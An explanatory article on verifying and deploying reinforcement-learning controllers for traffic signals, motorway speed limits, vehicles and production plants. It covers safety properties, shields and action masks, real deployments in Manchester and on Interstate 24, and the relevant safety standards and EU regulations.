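# Trust in reinforcement learning for physical control, and what formal models can verify

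## What a learned controller is and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which are programs that repeatedly read the condition of a physical system and decide what the system should do next. A controller whose decision rule came from this training is a learned controller. The rule is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands of coefficients, or weights. The training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. Whoever has to approve a learned controller for a production plant, a vehicle or a set of traffic signals therefore knows that it works in the cases people have tried, but cannot learn how it will behave in other cases simply by reading the rule.

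Three small systems illustrate this: a four-way junction with traffic lights, a factory buffer that holds parts between two machines, and a car that follows another car.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action.

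Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a simulated junction in these terms. The state consists of 16 numbers, which are the number of cars in each of eight lanes and how long the longest-waiting car in each lane has stood there. There are nine actions: turn one of four groups of lanes green, turn one of them red, or leave the lights alone. In the best training runs, the reward depended only on waiting times.

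The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A common route to such a policy is Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, Watkins's university, traces to his doctoral thesis. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. It estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program corrects one of these numbers:

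Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q in the current state.

A buffer with room for three parts has four states (zero to three parts). With two actions, running the upstream machine or holding it, the table has eight entries. Suppose the buffer holds two parts, the entry for "run" is 5, the step earns a reward of 1, and the highest entry in the next state is 6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.14. The program needs only samples of what happened, not a description of the machines, which is a large part of the method's appeal where the dynamics are unknown or hard to write down.

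A convergence theorem shows that the entries in a table like this one approach the true optimal values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. "Optimal" here means the best *average* result as measured by the reward. A buffer overflow that happens once in ten thousand steps may lower that average only slightly, so an optimal policy can still allow it.

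### When a neural network stores the values

The junction is too big for a table, which would need 10¹⁶ rows even if each of the 16 numbers took only ten levels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) also pointed out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate entries do not generalise, so experience with nine waiting cars does not help with ten. Their deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one estimated Q value per action, so a single pass is enough to pick an action. They used it to play video games from screen images. For the junction, Sachweh and colleagues needed only two internal layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape with 16 inputs and nine outputs has about 5,800 weights, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many for a person to read.

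Training now adjusts all the weights, rather than overwriting one entry, so that the network's output for (s, a) moves towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The same weights produce the values for every other state, so each correction also shifts estimates unrelated to the step just taken, as well as the target itself. Researchers had known for years that this could make the values oscillate or grow without limit. Mnih and colleagues countered it with experience replay, in which the program stores past steps and trains on a random selection of them. This breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive samples. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) names a second stabiliser, the target network, which is a copy of the network that supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally. Both methods make training steadier in practice, but neither restores the theorem that held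 for the table.

The junction experiment also shows that a network can score well and still often choose actions that break rules the reward leaves out. Sachweh and colleagues ran their two best unconstrained networks 200 times each. Average waiting times were low, but the highest-valued action broke the junction's rules about 35% of the time for one network and 39% for the other. A filter caught these choices and substituted "do nothing". The filter was also active in training, so a forbidden choice was penalized no more than inaction, and a network trained without the filter might behave quite differently. The count also seems to include harmless, redundant actions, such as turning a red light red. Even with these reservations, the training improved waiting times, which were what the reward measured.

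### A rule that an engineer can read

Conventional signal control is very different. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a US handbook since replaced by a second edition (2015), describes two basic modes. Pre-timed control runs through green, yellow and red intervals of fixed length in a fixed order. Actuated control uses vehicle detectors to call and extend greens, within limits that an engineer sets. These limits include a minimum green, which gives drivers time to react, and a maximum green, which caps how long one direction can stay green while others wait. The reasons for these numbers can be inspected. For instance, where the only detector is some way upstream, the minimum green in seconds is 3 + 2n, where n is the number of vehicles that fit between the detector and the stop line.

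An engineer can use such settings to work out what will happen in situations that have never occurred. Suppose four phases follow each other in fixed order, each with a maximum green of 30 seconds and then 5 seconds of yellow and red. A driver who just misses the green waits at most 5 + 3 × 35 = 110 seconds. This limit holds even if a detector fails and reports traffic continuously. Similarly, a hand-tuned controller for the following car accelerates in proportion to the excess gap and brakes in proportion to the closing speed, with two coefficients that an engineer can vary and argue about.

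Pre-timed control sacrifices performance. The Federal Highway Administration acknowledges that it cannot make up for unplanned swings in traffic. At the junction simulated by Sachweh and colleagues, two repeating signal sequences gave average waits of about 17 and 25 time steps, against 7 to 8 for the unconstrained networks. One simulated junction with two home-made baselines is weak evidence about real streets, but the difference explains why people keep trying learned controllers.

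### The closed loop and its requirements

A readable rule can still be unsafe, because the controller and the system it controls form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next state and that state determines the next action. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a self-driving car with three simple components. One planned the path. Another braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came too near an obstacle. The third limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a tight turn towards a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept the car from following its path, so the car strayed and the brakes came on. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component did what its designers intended,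 but their interaction caused the fault under an unlucky choice of parameters.

What matters to an assessor is therefore a statement about the closed loop. A requirement is a precise statement of what the loop must or must not do, and most requirements are of one of two kinds, or a combination. A safety property requires that something bad never happens: at the junction, two conflicting directions never have green at the same time. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens: every queue eventually gets a green. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and the two requirements become

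□ (¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) and □ (q₁ → ◇ g₁)

where g₁ and g₂ stand for "light 1 is green" and "light 2 is green", and q₁ for "a queue is waiting at light 1".

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run. They proved that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, and they noted that the two kinds need different proofs. A safety proof uses a condition that holds at the start, survives every possible step and excludes the bad event, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of phases left before a given queue has its turn.

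No finite test can refute "every queue is eventually served", because a queue that has waited an hour might get its green in the next second. If an assessor writes "within 120 seconds" instead, the requirement becomes a safety property, and a stopwatch can catch a violation. But safety properties alone are easy to satisfy. A post in the newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a junction that stays red on all sides never shows two conflicting greens. Traffic engineers use something close to this as a fallback. Under the Texas road authority's rules in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, the signals go to flashing red on all approaches when a separate device called a conflict monitor senses a malfunction.

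### Testing, explanation, verification and trust

Discussions of learned controllers often run four things together, and they give an assessor quite different grounds for approval.

Testing means running the closed loop, in simulation or on the real system, and checking the runs against the requirement. It can reveal violations and support an estimate of how often they occur, but it cannot establish that there are none. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider it inadequate for ruling out violations in autonomous systems, where design faults may show only under a rare combination of conditions.

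Verification means proving that the requirement holds in every case a model covers. When the proof fails, a verification tool can often give the engineer a useful counterexample, a specific run that violates the requirement.

An explanation gives the reason the controller produced a given output, for example that the long queue on the northern approach weighed most in the decision. People need explanations to investigate incidents and repair designs. But explaining a controller is different from proving it safe, since an accurate explanation may describe an unsafe rule and a proof can hold for a network that nobody understands. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore treats sampling-based failure search, formal analysis and explainability as separate methods.

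Trust is a judgement people make, and it can be stronger or weaker than the evidence supports. A successful demonstration, for example, can lead people to trust a controller too much. Sachweh and colleagues attribute the lack of trust in learned controllers partly to the fact that the models cannot be verified. That is plausible, but their experiments measured waiting times and broken rules, not trust. A proof gives people a reason to rely on a controller, but they may still choose not to.

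### What a proof covers

Every proof of this kind has a requirement, a model and a set of starting states. In an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, two traffic lights switch independently between red and green, and both start red. The requirement is that they are never both green. Together the lights have four possible states: both red, only the first green, only the second green, and both green. The requirement fails because switching the first light and then the second makes both green. If a rule is added that a light may turn green only while the other is red, the system can reach only the first three states, so the requirement holds for every run of any length. The result would still hold however a learned controller chose the switching times, as long as the rule stayed in force.

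The result may no longer hold if the requirement, the starting state or the model changes. The requirement "light 1 eventually turns green" fails, for example, because the second light may switch back and forth forever while the first stays red. If both lights start green, perhaps after a faulty restart, the bad event has happened before the rule first applies. The model also omits the yellow phase, cars still crossing when the light changes, and a lamp that shows green when the controller has commanded red. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say that the guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual system.

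The requirement can also be wrong. In software engineering, Pezze and Young distinguish conformity with a written specification from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' real needs. Sometimes the written rules conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where driving handbooks advise leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road, a vehicle may be unable to pass a badly parked car without breaking one of these rules. No verification tool can decide which one to break, so someone has to rank the rules first.

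For a learned controller, formal structure can enter in three places:

- Engineers can prove something about the trained network itself, typically by computing a reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can get into from given starting states.
- They can leave the network unproved and put a constraint around it, such as a shield computed from a Petri net or another formal model of what is permitted, so that forbidden actions never reach the controlled system.
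- They can do without the network in service and use a policy in a form that people or tools can check directly, such as a small decision tree.

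## What has kept learned controllers out of plants, vehicles and traffic signals

Few learned controllers are in service. A British company has used one to run traffic signals in Greater Manchester, and Tennessee uses another to set speed limits on a busy motorway. An assessor can learn more about the obstacles from the terms of these deployments than from the far more numerous simulation results, because the engineers had to decide which actions the controller could never take and who could overrule it.

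### Four barriers at the junction

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reviews the research on learned traffic signal control and identifies four barriers to deployment: uncertain detection, unreliable communications, compliance and interpretability, and the mix of road users.

A simulator gives a signal controller the exact length of every queue, but a real junction relies on imperfect sensors. Wire loops under the road detect cars accurately until they wear out. The cameras and radar units that increasingly replace them are less accurate in bad weather, and cameras are also less accurate at night. In a systematic review by Noaeen and colleagues, on which Chen and colleagues draw, 67% of the papers did not say where the controller would get the data it needs. Some researchers have added random errors to the queue lengths during training or simulated detectors that fail. Using less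 detailed data may also help. In one experiment, speed and lane occupancy, which loops can measure, served a controller almost as well as the exact position of every vehicle, but in another, coarser inputs made a controller worse at coping with sudden shifts in traffic.

Coordination between neighbouring junctions depends on communications. About 90% of signal systems in the United States have three levels, with a traffic management centre at the top, master controllers in the field and a local controller at each junction. Agencies report that weak wireless signals delay or lose messages between them. A learned controller that uses the current queue length at a neighbouring junction must therefore also work when that figure is old or missing. Researchers have given this problem little attention.

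Chen and colleagues treat compliance and interpretability as the central obstacles to using learned controllers for traffic signals. A road authority wants assurance that the controller respects minimum green times and similar limits. It also wants to audit and adjust the signal plans, which is hard with a neural network. The limits vary from place to place. The US federal manual leaves the lengths of the yellow and all-red clearance intervals to engineering judgement, and states add their own recommendations. Some researchers pass the network's output through conventional signal logic before it reaches the lights, and others approximate the network with a decision tree.

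Chen and colleagues cite Noaeen's review, which found that of 160 papers on learned signal control, only three modelled any vehicles other than private ones and only one modelled pedestrians. These figures somewhat understate the work done, since Chen and colleagues found several more papers that deal with pedestrians and others that give priority to trams, buses or emergency vehicles. But they knew of no learned controller whose actions included a common safety measure, the head start of a few seconds that pedestrians get before turning cars may move. The state used in Sachweh and colleagues' simulated junction also leaves out a person waiting at the kerb, and more training cannot correct that omission.

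### Live trials in Manchester and Cambridge

Chen and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed a learned signal controller. By then Vivacity Labs had been testing one on live traffic for more than two years. *Vivacity demos AI junction control* (Dron, 2021) reports that the company installed its first in January 2020 on the ring road between Manchester and Salford. By September the system was controlling three neighbouring junctions at once, according to Traffic Technology Today (2020). In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company confirms that the method was reinforcement learning. It trained the controller in a simulation calibrated with data from its own roadside sensors, which also supplied the live data.

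Chen and colleagues had searched Google Scholar, where commercial trials are hard to find. Two years later, *GuideLight* (2024), a research paper on practical signal control, still mistakenly stated that no real-world deployment existed.

Vivacity gave the controller more freedom in steps. At first it controlled three junctions separately, and later a single network made the decisions for five. Staff initially watched the system constantly, then built alerts for faults and poor performance. In 2021 they let the controller run one junction from 7 am to 7 pm without constant supervision, in a trial that compared it with the existing control.

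How much the controller gained depends heavily on what it replaced. Vivacity's early figure for Manchester was a 30% cut in journey times on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme that later ran a pilot in Cambridge, gives 23% for one junction in Salford. The Cambridge pilot compared the controller with MOVA, one of two programs that have dominated signal control in Britain, after engineers had recently recalibrated it. Journey times for motor traffic were about the same under both. Vivacity says that SCOOT, the other program, often loses up to 30% of its performance over time because recalibration is manual and expensive. Some of the gain in Manchester may therefore have been achievable by recalibrating the existing system.

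Simulations also show smaller gains over better-tuned signals. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46% against fixed timings and by 34% against actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used an actuated controller that the researchers had first optimised, and found a gain of 11 to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. The junctions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a road authority with well-tuned signals has less to gain for the same cost of approval.

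Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) set out plans for a 12-month pilot that would measure bus journeys and the waits of cyclists and pedestrians as well as queues. The programme later reported significant benefits for pedestrians and cyclists. The company's chief executive attributed these to better detection. If that is right, a conventional controller with the same sensors might have achieved some of them too.

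The trial also led VivaCity, as the company is now called, to add a choice between a fixed and a variable order of signal stages. This matters because, according to *GuideLight*, almost all research controllers can jump to any of eight phases, while real junctions commonly repeat a fixed sequence that drivers find easier to follow. The company offered the system to councils under an early adopter programme, and VivaCity's *smart junctions early adopter programme* now describes it as the predecessor of the company's current signal products. A council that wants to rely on the Manchester and Cambridge results should therefore ask whether the newer products still use reinforcement learning.

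### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The best-documented deployment in road traffic controls speed limits rather than signals. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville with 67 overhead gantries, each of which displays 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph and can change every 30 seconds. Each gantry uses a copy of the same neural network, which takes only five numbers as input: the traffic speed and occupancy at the gantry's own sensor and at the next sensor upstream, and the limit just chosen at the next gantry downstream.

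Zhang and colleagues trained the network in simulation, with eight gantries on a seven-mile road, and tested it on a simulated copy of the westbound carriageway. From January 2024 they fed the network live sensor data without letting it post anything. It took control on 8 March 2024 and was still running when they published. Each new software version is tested on live data for about a month and then goes through an acceptance test with the road authority's own system.

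Federal rules allow the posted speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach a queue. The network's reward encouraged compliance but could not guarantee it, so the engineers added an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the network chooses. If the next gantry downstream shows 40, the network can pick only 30, 40 or 50.

The system then applies three corrections, which Zhang and colleagues call safety guards. The first keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of the traffic, because the traffic management centre wants limits it can explain to drivers. The second enforces local maximum speeds, which operators can lower for roadworks. The third removes isolated peaks, so that a driver who would have passed 30, 60 and 50 sees 30, 50 and 50. The centre's software then checks the limits again before it posts them. This check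 is useful because a later correction can undo the mask's effect. For example, if a local maximum cuts one gantry from 70 to 55, the gantry before it may still show 70, a drop of 15 between the two.

Over six months and 34 million decisions, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the policy's choice reached the road unaltered:

| | All gantries | Gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
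| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The abstract's "up to 98%" is the most favourable of these figures. The low figures in the first column are harmless, because a few gantries have lower maximum speeds that the shared network does not account for, and a guard corrects it whenever traffic is light. But during the eastbound peak, when the limits matter most, the guards changed more than one decision in eight even on standard gantries. The table also counts a decision as the policy's own after the mask has acted, so it does not show how often the network would have chosen a forbidden drop without the mask.

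The system correctly warned drivers of slower traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement on the rule-based program it replaced, and it reacted to unexpected congestion with a 75% shorter delay. Crashes fell by 26% from one year to the next, and secondary crashes fell by half. Zhang and colleagues call the crash figures preliminary. The comparison is with a period without variable speed limits, so it cannot separate the effect of the learned policy from that of having variable limits at all, or from other changes on the road.

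Mistakes in setting a speed limit also carry fairly little risk. The training simulation assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply, although those drivers also slow the traffic behind them. A poor limit makes the road somewhat less safe, whereas a green light at the wrong moment can cause a collision within seconds.

### Vehicles

The largest field test of learned controllers in cars meant to smooth traffic took place on the same motorway. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes how, in November 2022, Jang and colleagues put them on 100 vehicles in ordinary traffic to damp the waves of braking that travel backwards through a dense stream of cars. Each controller has the same task as the following car in the earlier examples, but its reward is different because it keeps its distance for the benefit of everyone behind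 it.

A research test with 100 vehicles does not show how much commercial driving systems depend on reinforcement learning. Separate parts of driving software recognise objects, predict what other road users will do, choose a path, and turn the path into steering and braking. Developers can train the first two from labelled images and recorded traffic without reinforcement learning. A manufacturer that describes its car as driven by AI has not said how the car chooses its actions, so an assessor has to ask about each part.

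Learning by trial and error on a public road is unacceptable if the errors include collisions. Developers therefore rely on simulators, which have to reproduce how other drivers behave, including how they react to the learned controller. Zhang and colleagues report that simulations leave out factors such as varied driver behaviour, mixed vehicle types, weather, and late or inaccurate sensor data.

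### Production plants

A production plant is more controlled than a road, but experiments there use up material and can damage machines. There can also be too many cases to test. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Heik, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt simulated four stations of an assembly line at a Dresden university, where carriers take workpieces through three operations in a fixed order. With six carriers and operation times that vary by up to three seconds either way, they counted 323 million possible starting states and 64 possible combinations of decisions, so covering every case would take 20.7 billion experiments. At one minute each on the real line, those experiments would take about 39,000 years.

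Reinforcement learning is attractive because the learner does not need to see every case. In the hardest setting that Heik and colleagues tested, the best method averaged 0.89 after about 5,600 training episodes, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible schedule and 1 the best. A plant manager would also want to know what happens in the worst cases, which an average does not show. Heik and colleagues compared the policy with known best schedules for a sample of starting states. They call this formal verification, but it is testing in the sense used here. They acknowledge that checking a policy by its reward cannot guarantee that it is safe.

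Instead of experimenting on the production line, engineers usually use a digital twin, a simulation they keep matched to the real plant. The match is never perfect, and it drifts as tools wear and products change. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins for Intelligent Automation*, Cronrath (2023) found that learning was of limited use in compensating for a fixed, systematic mismatch. Ordinary search methods that exploit known properties of the problem needed fewer trials and gave better results. Learning had some merit where every product is different.

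The energy a learned controller saves may not justify the cost of using it. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) modelled a tool factory's compressed-air supply, with three 30-kilowatt compressors, from two weeks of measurements. In a simulation of one representative day, using the factory's real demand, the learned controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one and kept the pressure below the limit of 8 bar. It has not run the actual compressors. Even if all three ran at full power all year, a 4% saving would be about 32 megawatt-hours. That saving would have to cover the cost of approval, monitoring and a new assessment whenever the equipment changed.

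The reward in this study penalises energy use, frequent switching and pressure above a reference value. As published, it has no term for pressure that is too low, although that is the problem that would affect the factory's machines first. Pressure did not fall too low in the simulated day, but saving energy pushes it down, so an assessor should ask which part of the design keeps it high enough.

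Bezold and colleagues attribute slow adoption in industry mainly to the black-box character of neural networks, their sensitivity to conditions unlike those in training, and their lack of verifiability. There are exceptions. Bezold and colleagues cite DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning for data-centre cooling, with efficiency gains of up to 40%. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, and the chemical maker JSR announced in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning program had controlled a distillation column for 35 days. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the program for regular use in 2023. These are largely the companies' own accounts. Both processes also change slowly enough for an operator to notice a problem and step in, but there would not be enough time to do so at a junction or in a car following another.

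### Operators who must take over

When an operator can step in, the controller's safety depends partly on whether they do so at the right time. Too many warnings wear down the operator's attention, but an operator who gets too few stops following the process and can't tell where the problem is when something goes wrong.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which about 100 entrants were asked for programs that run a simulated electricity grid and warn when they are likely to fail. The organisers wanted warnings because they expect human operators to stay in charge of grids for the foreseeable future. An artificial opponent disconnected power lines at unpredictable moments. The organisers scored each program on 24 simulated weeks, basing 70% of the score on operating cost and 30% on its alarms.

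An "attention budget" limits the alarms. Each alarm costs 1 unit, the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, and it can never exceed 3. A program can therefore raise three alarms in a row from a full budget and must then wait 16 hours for the next. An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and the ideal is 35 minutes, which gives the operator time to study the situation. Within that window the score is

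100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25)

where t is the warning time in minutes. A warning 20 minutes ahead earns 40 points, or about 27 if it names the wrong one of three regions. A blackout without a valid warning costs 200 points, and a week with no blackout earns the full 100.

The competition's design rewards a program for predicting its own failures, which is useful apart from any question of trust. Marot and colleagues assume rather than test that trust grows out of credibility, reliability and intimacy, where intimacy means roughly a working relationship that develops over time. The competition used an attention budget in place of a human operator, so a high score is evidence that a program can predict its failures in simulation. Testing whether operators would rely on the program appropriately would require recording when real operators took over and when they left it alone.

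### The protection that already exists

Traffic signals, process plants and cars already have devices that intervene when a controller goes wrong, whether or not the controller is learned. The simplest is the conflict monitor at a road junction, which measures the voltages on the lamp circuits and compares them with a fixed list of signals that may be on together. If conflicting greens appear for more than a fraction of a second, it overrides the controller and switches the signals to flashing red. Because it checks the lamp circuits rather than the controller's commands, it also catches wiring faults that light a green when the controller has commanded red.

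A safety shutdown system in a process plant has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the controller's. When the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the system cuts the feed or opens a vent, regardless of the controller's output. Automatic emergency braking in a car estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed, and brakes when that time is too short. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves two seconds.

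With such a device in place, some of the worst outcomes no longer depend on what the neural network does. An engineer can examine the device fully because it has few rules and one drastic response. But that response can interrupt normal operation too often. If a junction went to flashing red each time one of the networks that Sachweh and colleagues tested ranked a rule-breaking action highest, it would hardly ever work normally. Controllers that save energy or time also tend to operate close to a limit, since that is often where the savings are, so small disturbances can trigger a shutdown.

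Shutting down can itself be dangerous. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, consider a nuclear submarine that loses a coolant pump. Dropping the control rods protects the reactor but removes the vessel's main source of power. The reactor can instead keep running at reduced power while temperature differences circulate the coolant, but this is hard to control, especially when the submarine tilts. In a simplified simulation, a learned controller that switched eight heaters (a stand-in for the reactor's heat) kept the temperature below the limit at every tilt tested. But even a version trained to tolerate errors of up to 1 kelvin in the temperature readings let the temperature exceed the limit when the errors were much larger. Montana and colleagues say a safety-critical controller needs rigorous verification,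 among other things; they provide robustness tests and a readable approximation of the policy.

Protective devices also do nothing about failures their rules don't cover. A conflict monitor does not act when traffic on a side road waits for an hour, because no conflicting greens appear. It also does not detect an approaching fire engine, or that pedestrians should have had a head start. A sensor that stops the upstream machine when the parts buffer is full prevents an overflow, but it does not stop a bad policy from leaving the downstream machine without parts all afternoon.

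A safety device that intervenes only once danger appears may act too late. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 10 metres apart. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the second car's emergency braking starts half a second later with equal force. The second car covers 15 metres in that half-second, so it needs 15 metres more than the first to stop. It has only 10, so the cars collide. Preventing this requires a rule that limits the controller's ordinary decisions, so that the car is not following so closely when the emergency begins.

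## What an assessor asks for, and how much of it testing can supply

An assessor usually starts from a target for the whole installation, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, rather than from the neural network. The developer must show that the controller and the protection around it together meet that target. Safety standards set these targets, and the law increasingly requires a documented argument of the same kind. The most familiar evidence is a test record without failures. Its strength depends on how long the test ran and how closely it resembled real operation.

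### Targets in the standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries derive their own standards from it. It sorts safety functions, such as cutting the feed when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, into four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, or that the process calls on more than once a year, level 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows up to 10⁻⁸. For a function that is needed less often, the standard limits the probability that it fails when called on, from at most one in ten at level 1 to at most one in ten thousand at level 4.

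Engineers calculate these rates for hardware, whose parts fail at random. A faulty program fails in the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so the standard controls software faults through how people write and check the program: requirements traceable to the code, reviews, coding rules and, at higher levels, formal methods. These methods suit neural networks poorly, because no weight corresponds to a requirement and a reviewer cannot tell whether a weight is right. The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

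ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise, and how easily the driver could still prevent harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ an hour.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. If a learned car-following controller brakes too late because its training included no stopped lorries, it has not malfunctioned, since every part works as built. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and it requires the developer to reduce the hazardous ones, including those nobody has thought of yet. Finding the unknown ones largely means driving long distances and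 watching for surprises, so the limits of testing directly affect compliance with this standard.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI inside a vehicle. The developer must derive safety requirements for the trained component, show that the training and test data suit them, and keep monitoring the component in service. UL 4600, a US standard for products that operate without a human supervisor, centres on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address, but it sets no minimum mileage or pass mark.

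The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024), which covers safety systems in general, classifies uses of AI by their role and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technique. Roles range from making decisions inside a safety function to being so separate from the function that the AI cannot affect it. Existing standards may cover a technique fully, with extra measures, or not at all. If a learned controller decides when to run the machine that feeds the parts buffer, and a separate sensor stops that machine when the buffer is full, the controller's role is close to the harmless end of the range. A network that decides when to stop a press near a worker's hand is at the other end. TR 5469 contains no requirements, and the specification TS 22440 is meant to supply them.

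### The law in October 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, which could cover a learned signal controller. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the dates when the duties begin. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, says that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for AI in products listed in Annex I. The duties therefore begin on 2 December 2027 for road traffic and on 2 August 2028 for those products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date.

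Under recital 7 of the amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A supplier whose learned controller only shortens queues, while conventional logic enforces minimum green times, has a good argument that the high-risk duties do not apply. The argument is weaker if the same network decides how long pedestrians get to clear the crossing. The original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, so the supplier should check the amended Article 3(14) before relying on the recital. Because the high-risk category depends on the purpose the provider declares, a road authority cannot conclude that a controller outside it is safe.

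The amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this exempts AI in machinery from the Act's technical obligations. The main law for a machine builder is now *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The rule covers only learning that performs a safety function, so it would not apply to the buffer controller if the separate sensor alone prevents an overflow. It is less clear whether a network is still "self-evolving" when the builder fixes its weights before delivery, so a builder should settle this with the assessing body early.

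The EU has approved fully automated road vehicles since 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with anything in its path or crossing it. The tests place the smallest object that the car must detect in awkward places, such as behind a curve on a ramp, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft of the 2022 rules let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria, and so the accepted level of safety, for their own vehicles.

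In June 2026 a UN forum adopted identical rules for automated driving under two international agreements, but neither text binds manufacturers yet. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that the new regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest date is therefore late January 2027, and an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January. Canada, China and the United States belong to the 1998 agreement, which requires each country to write the rules into its own law first, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

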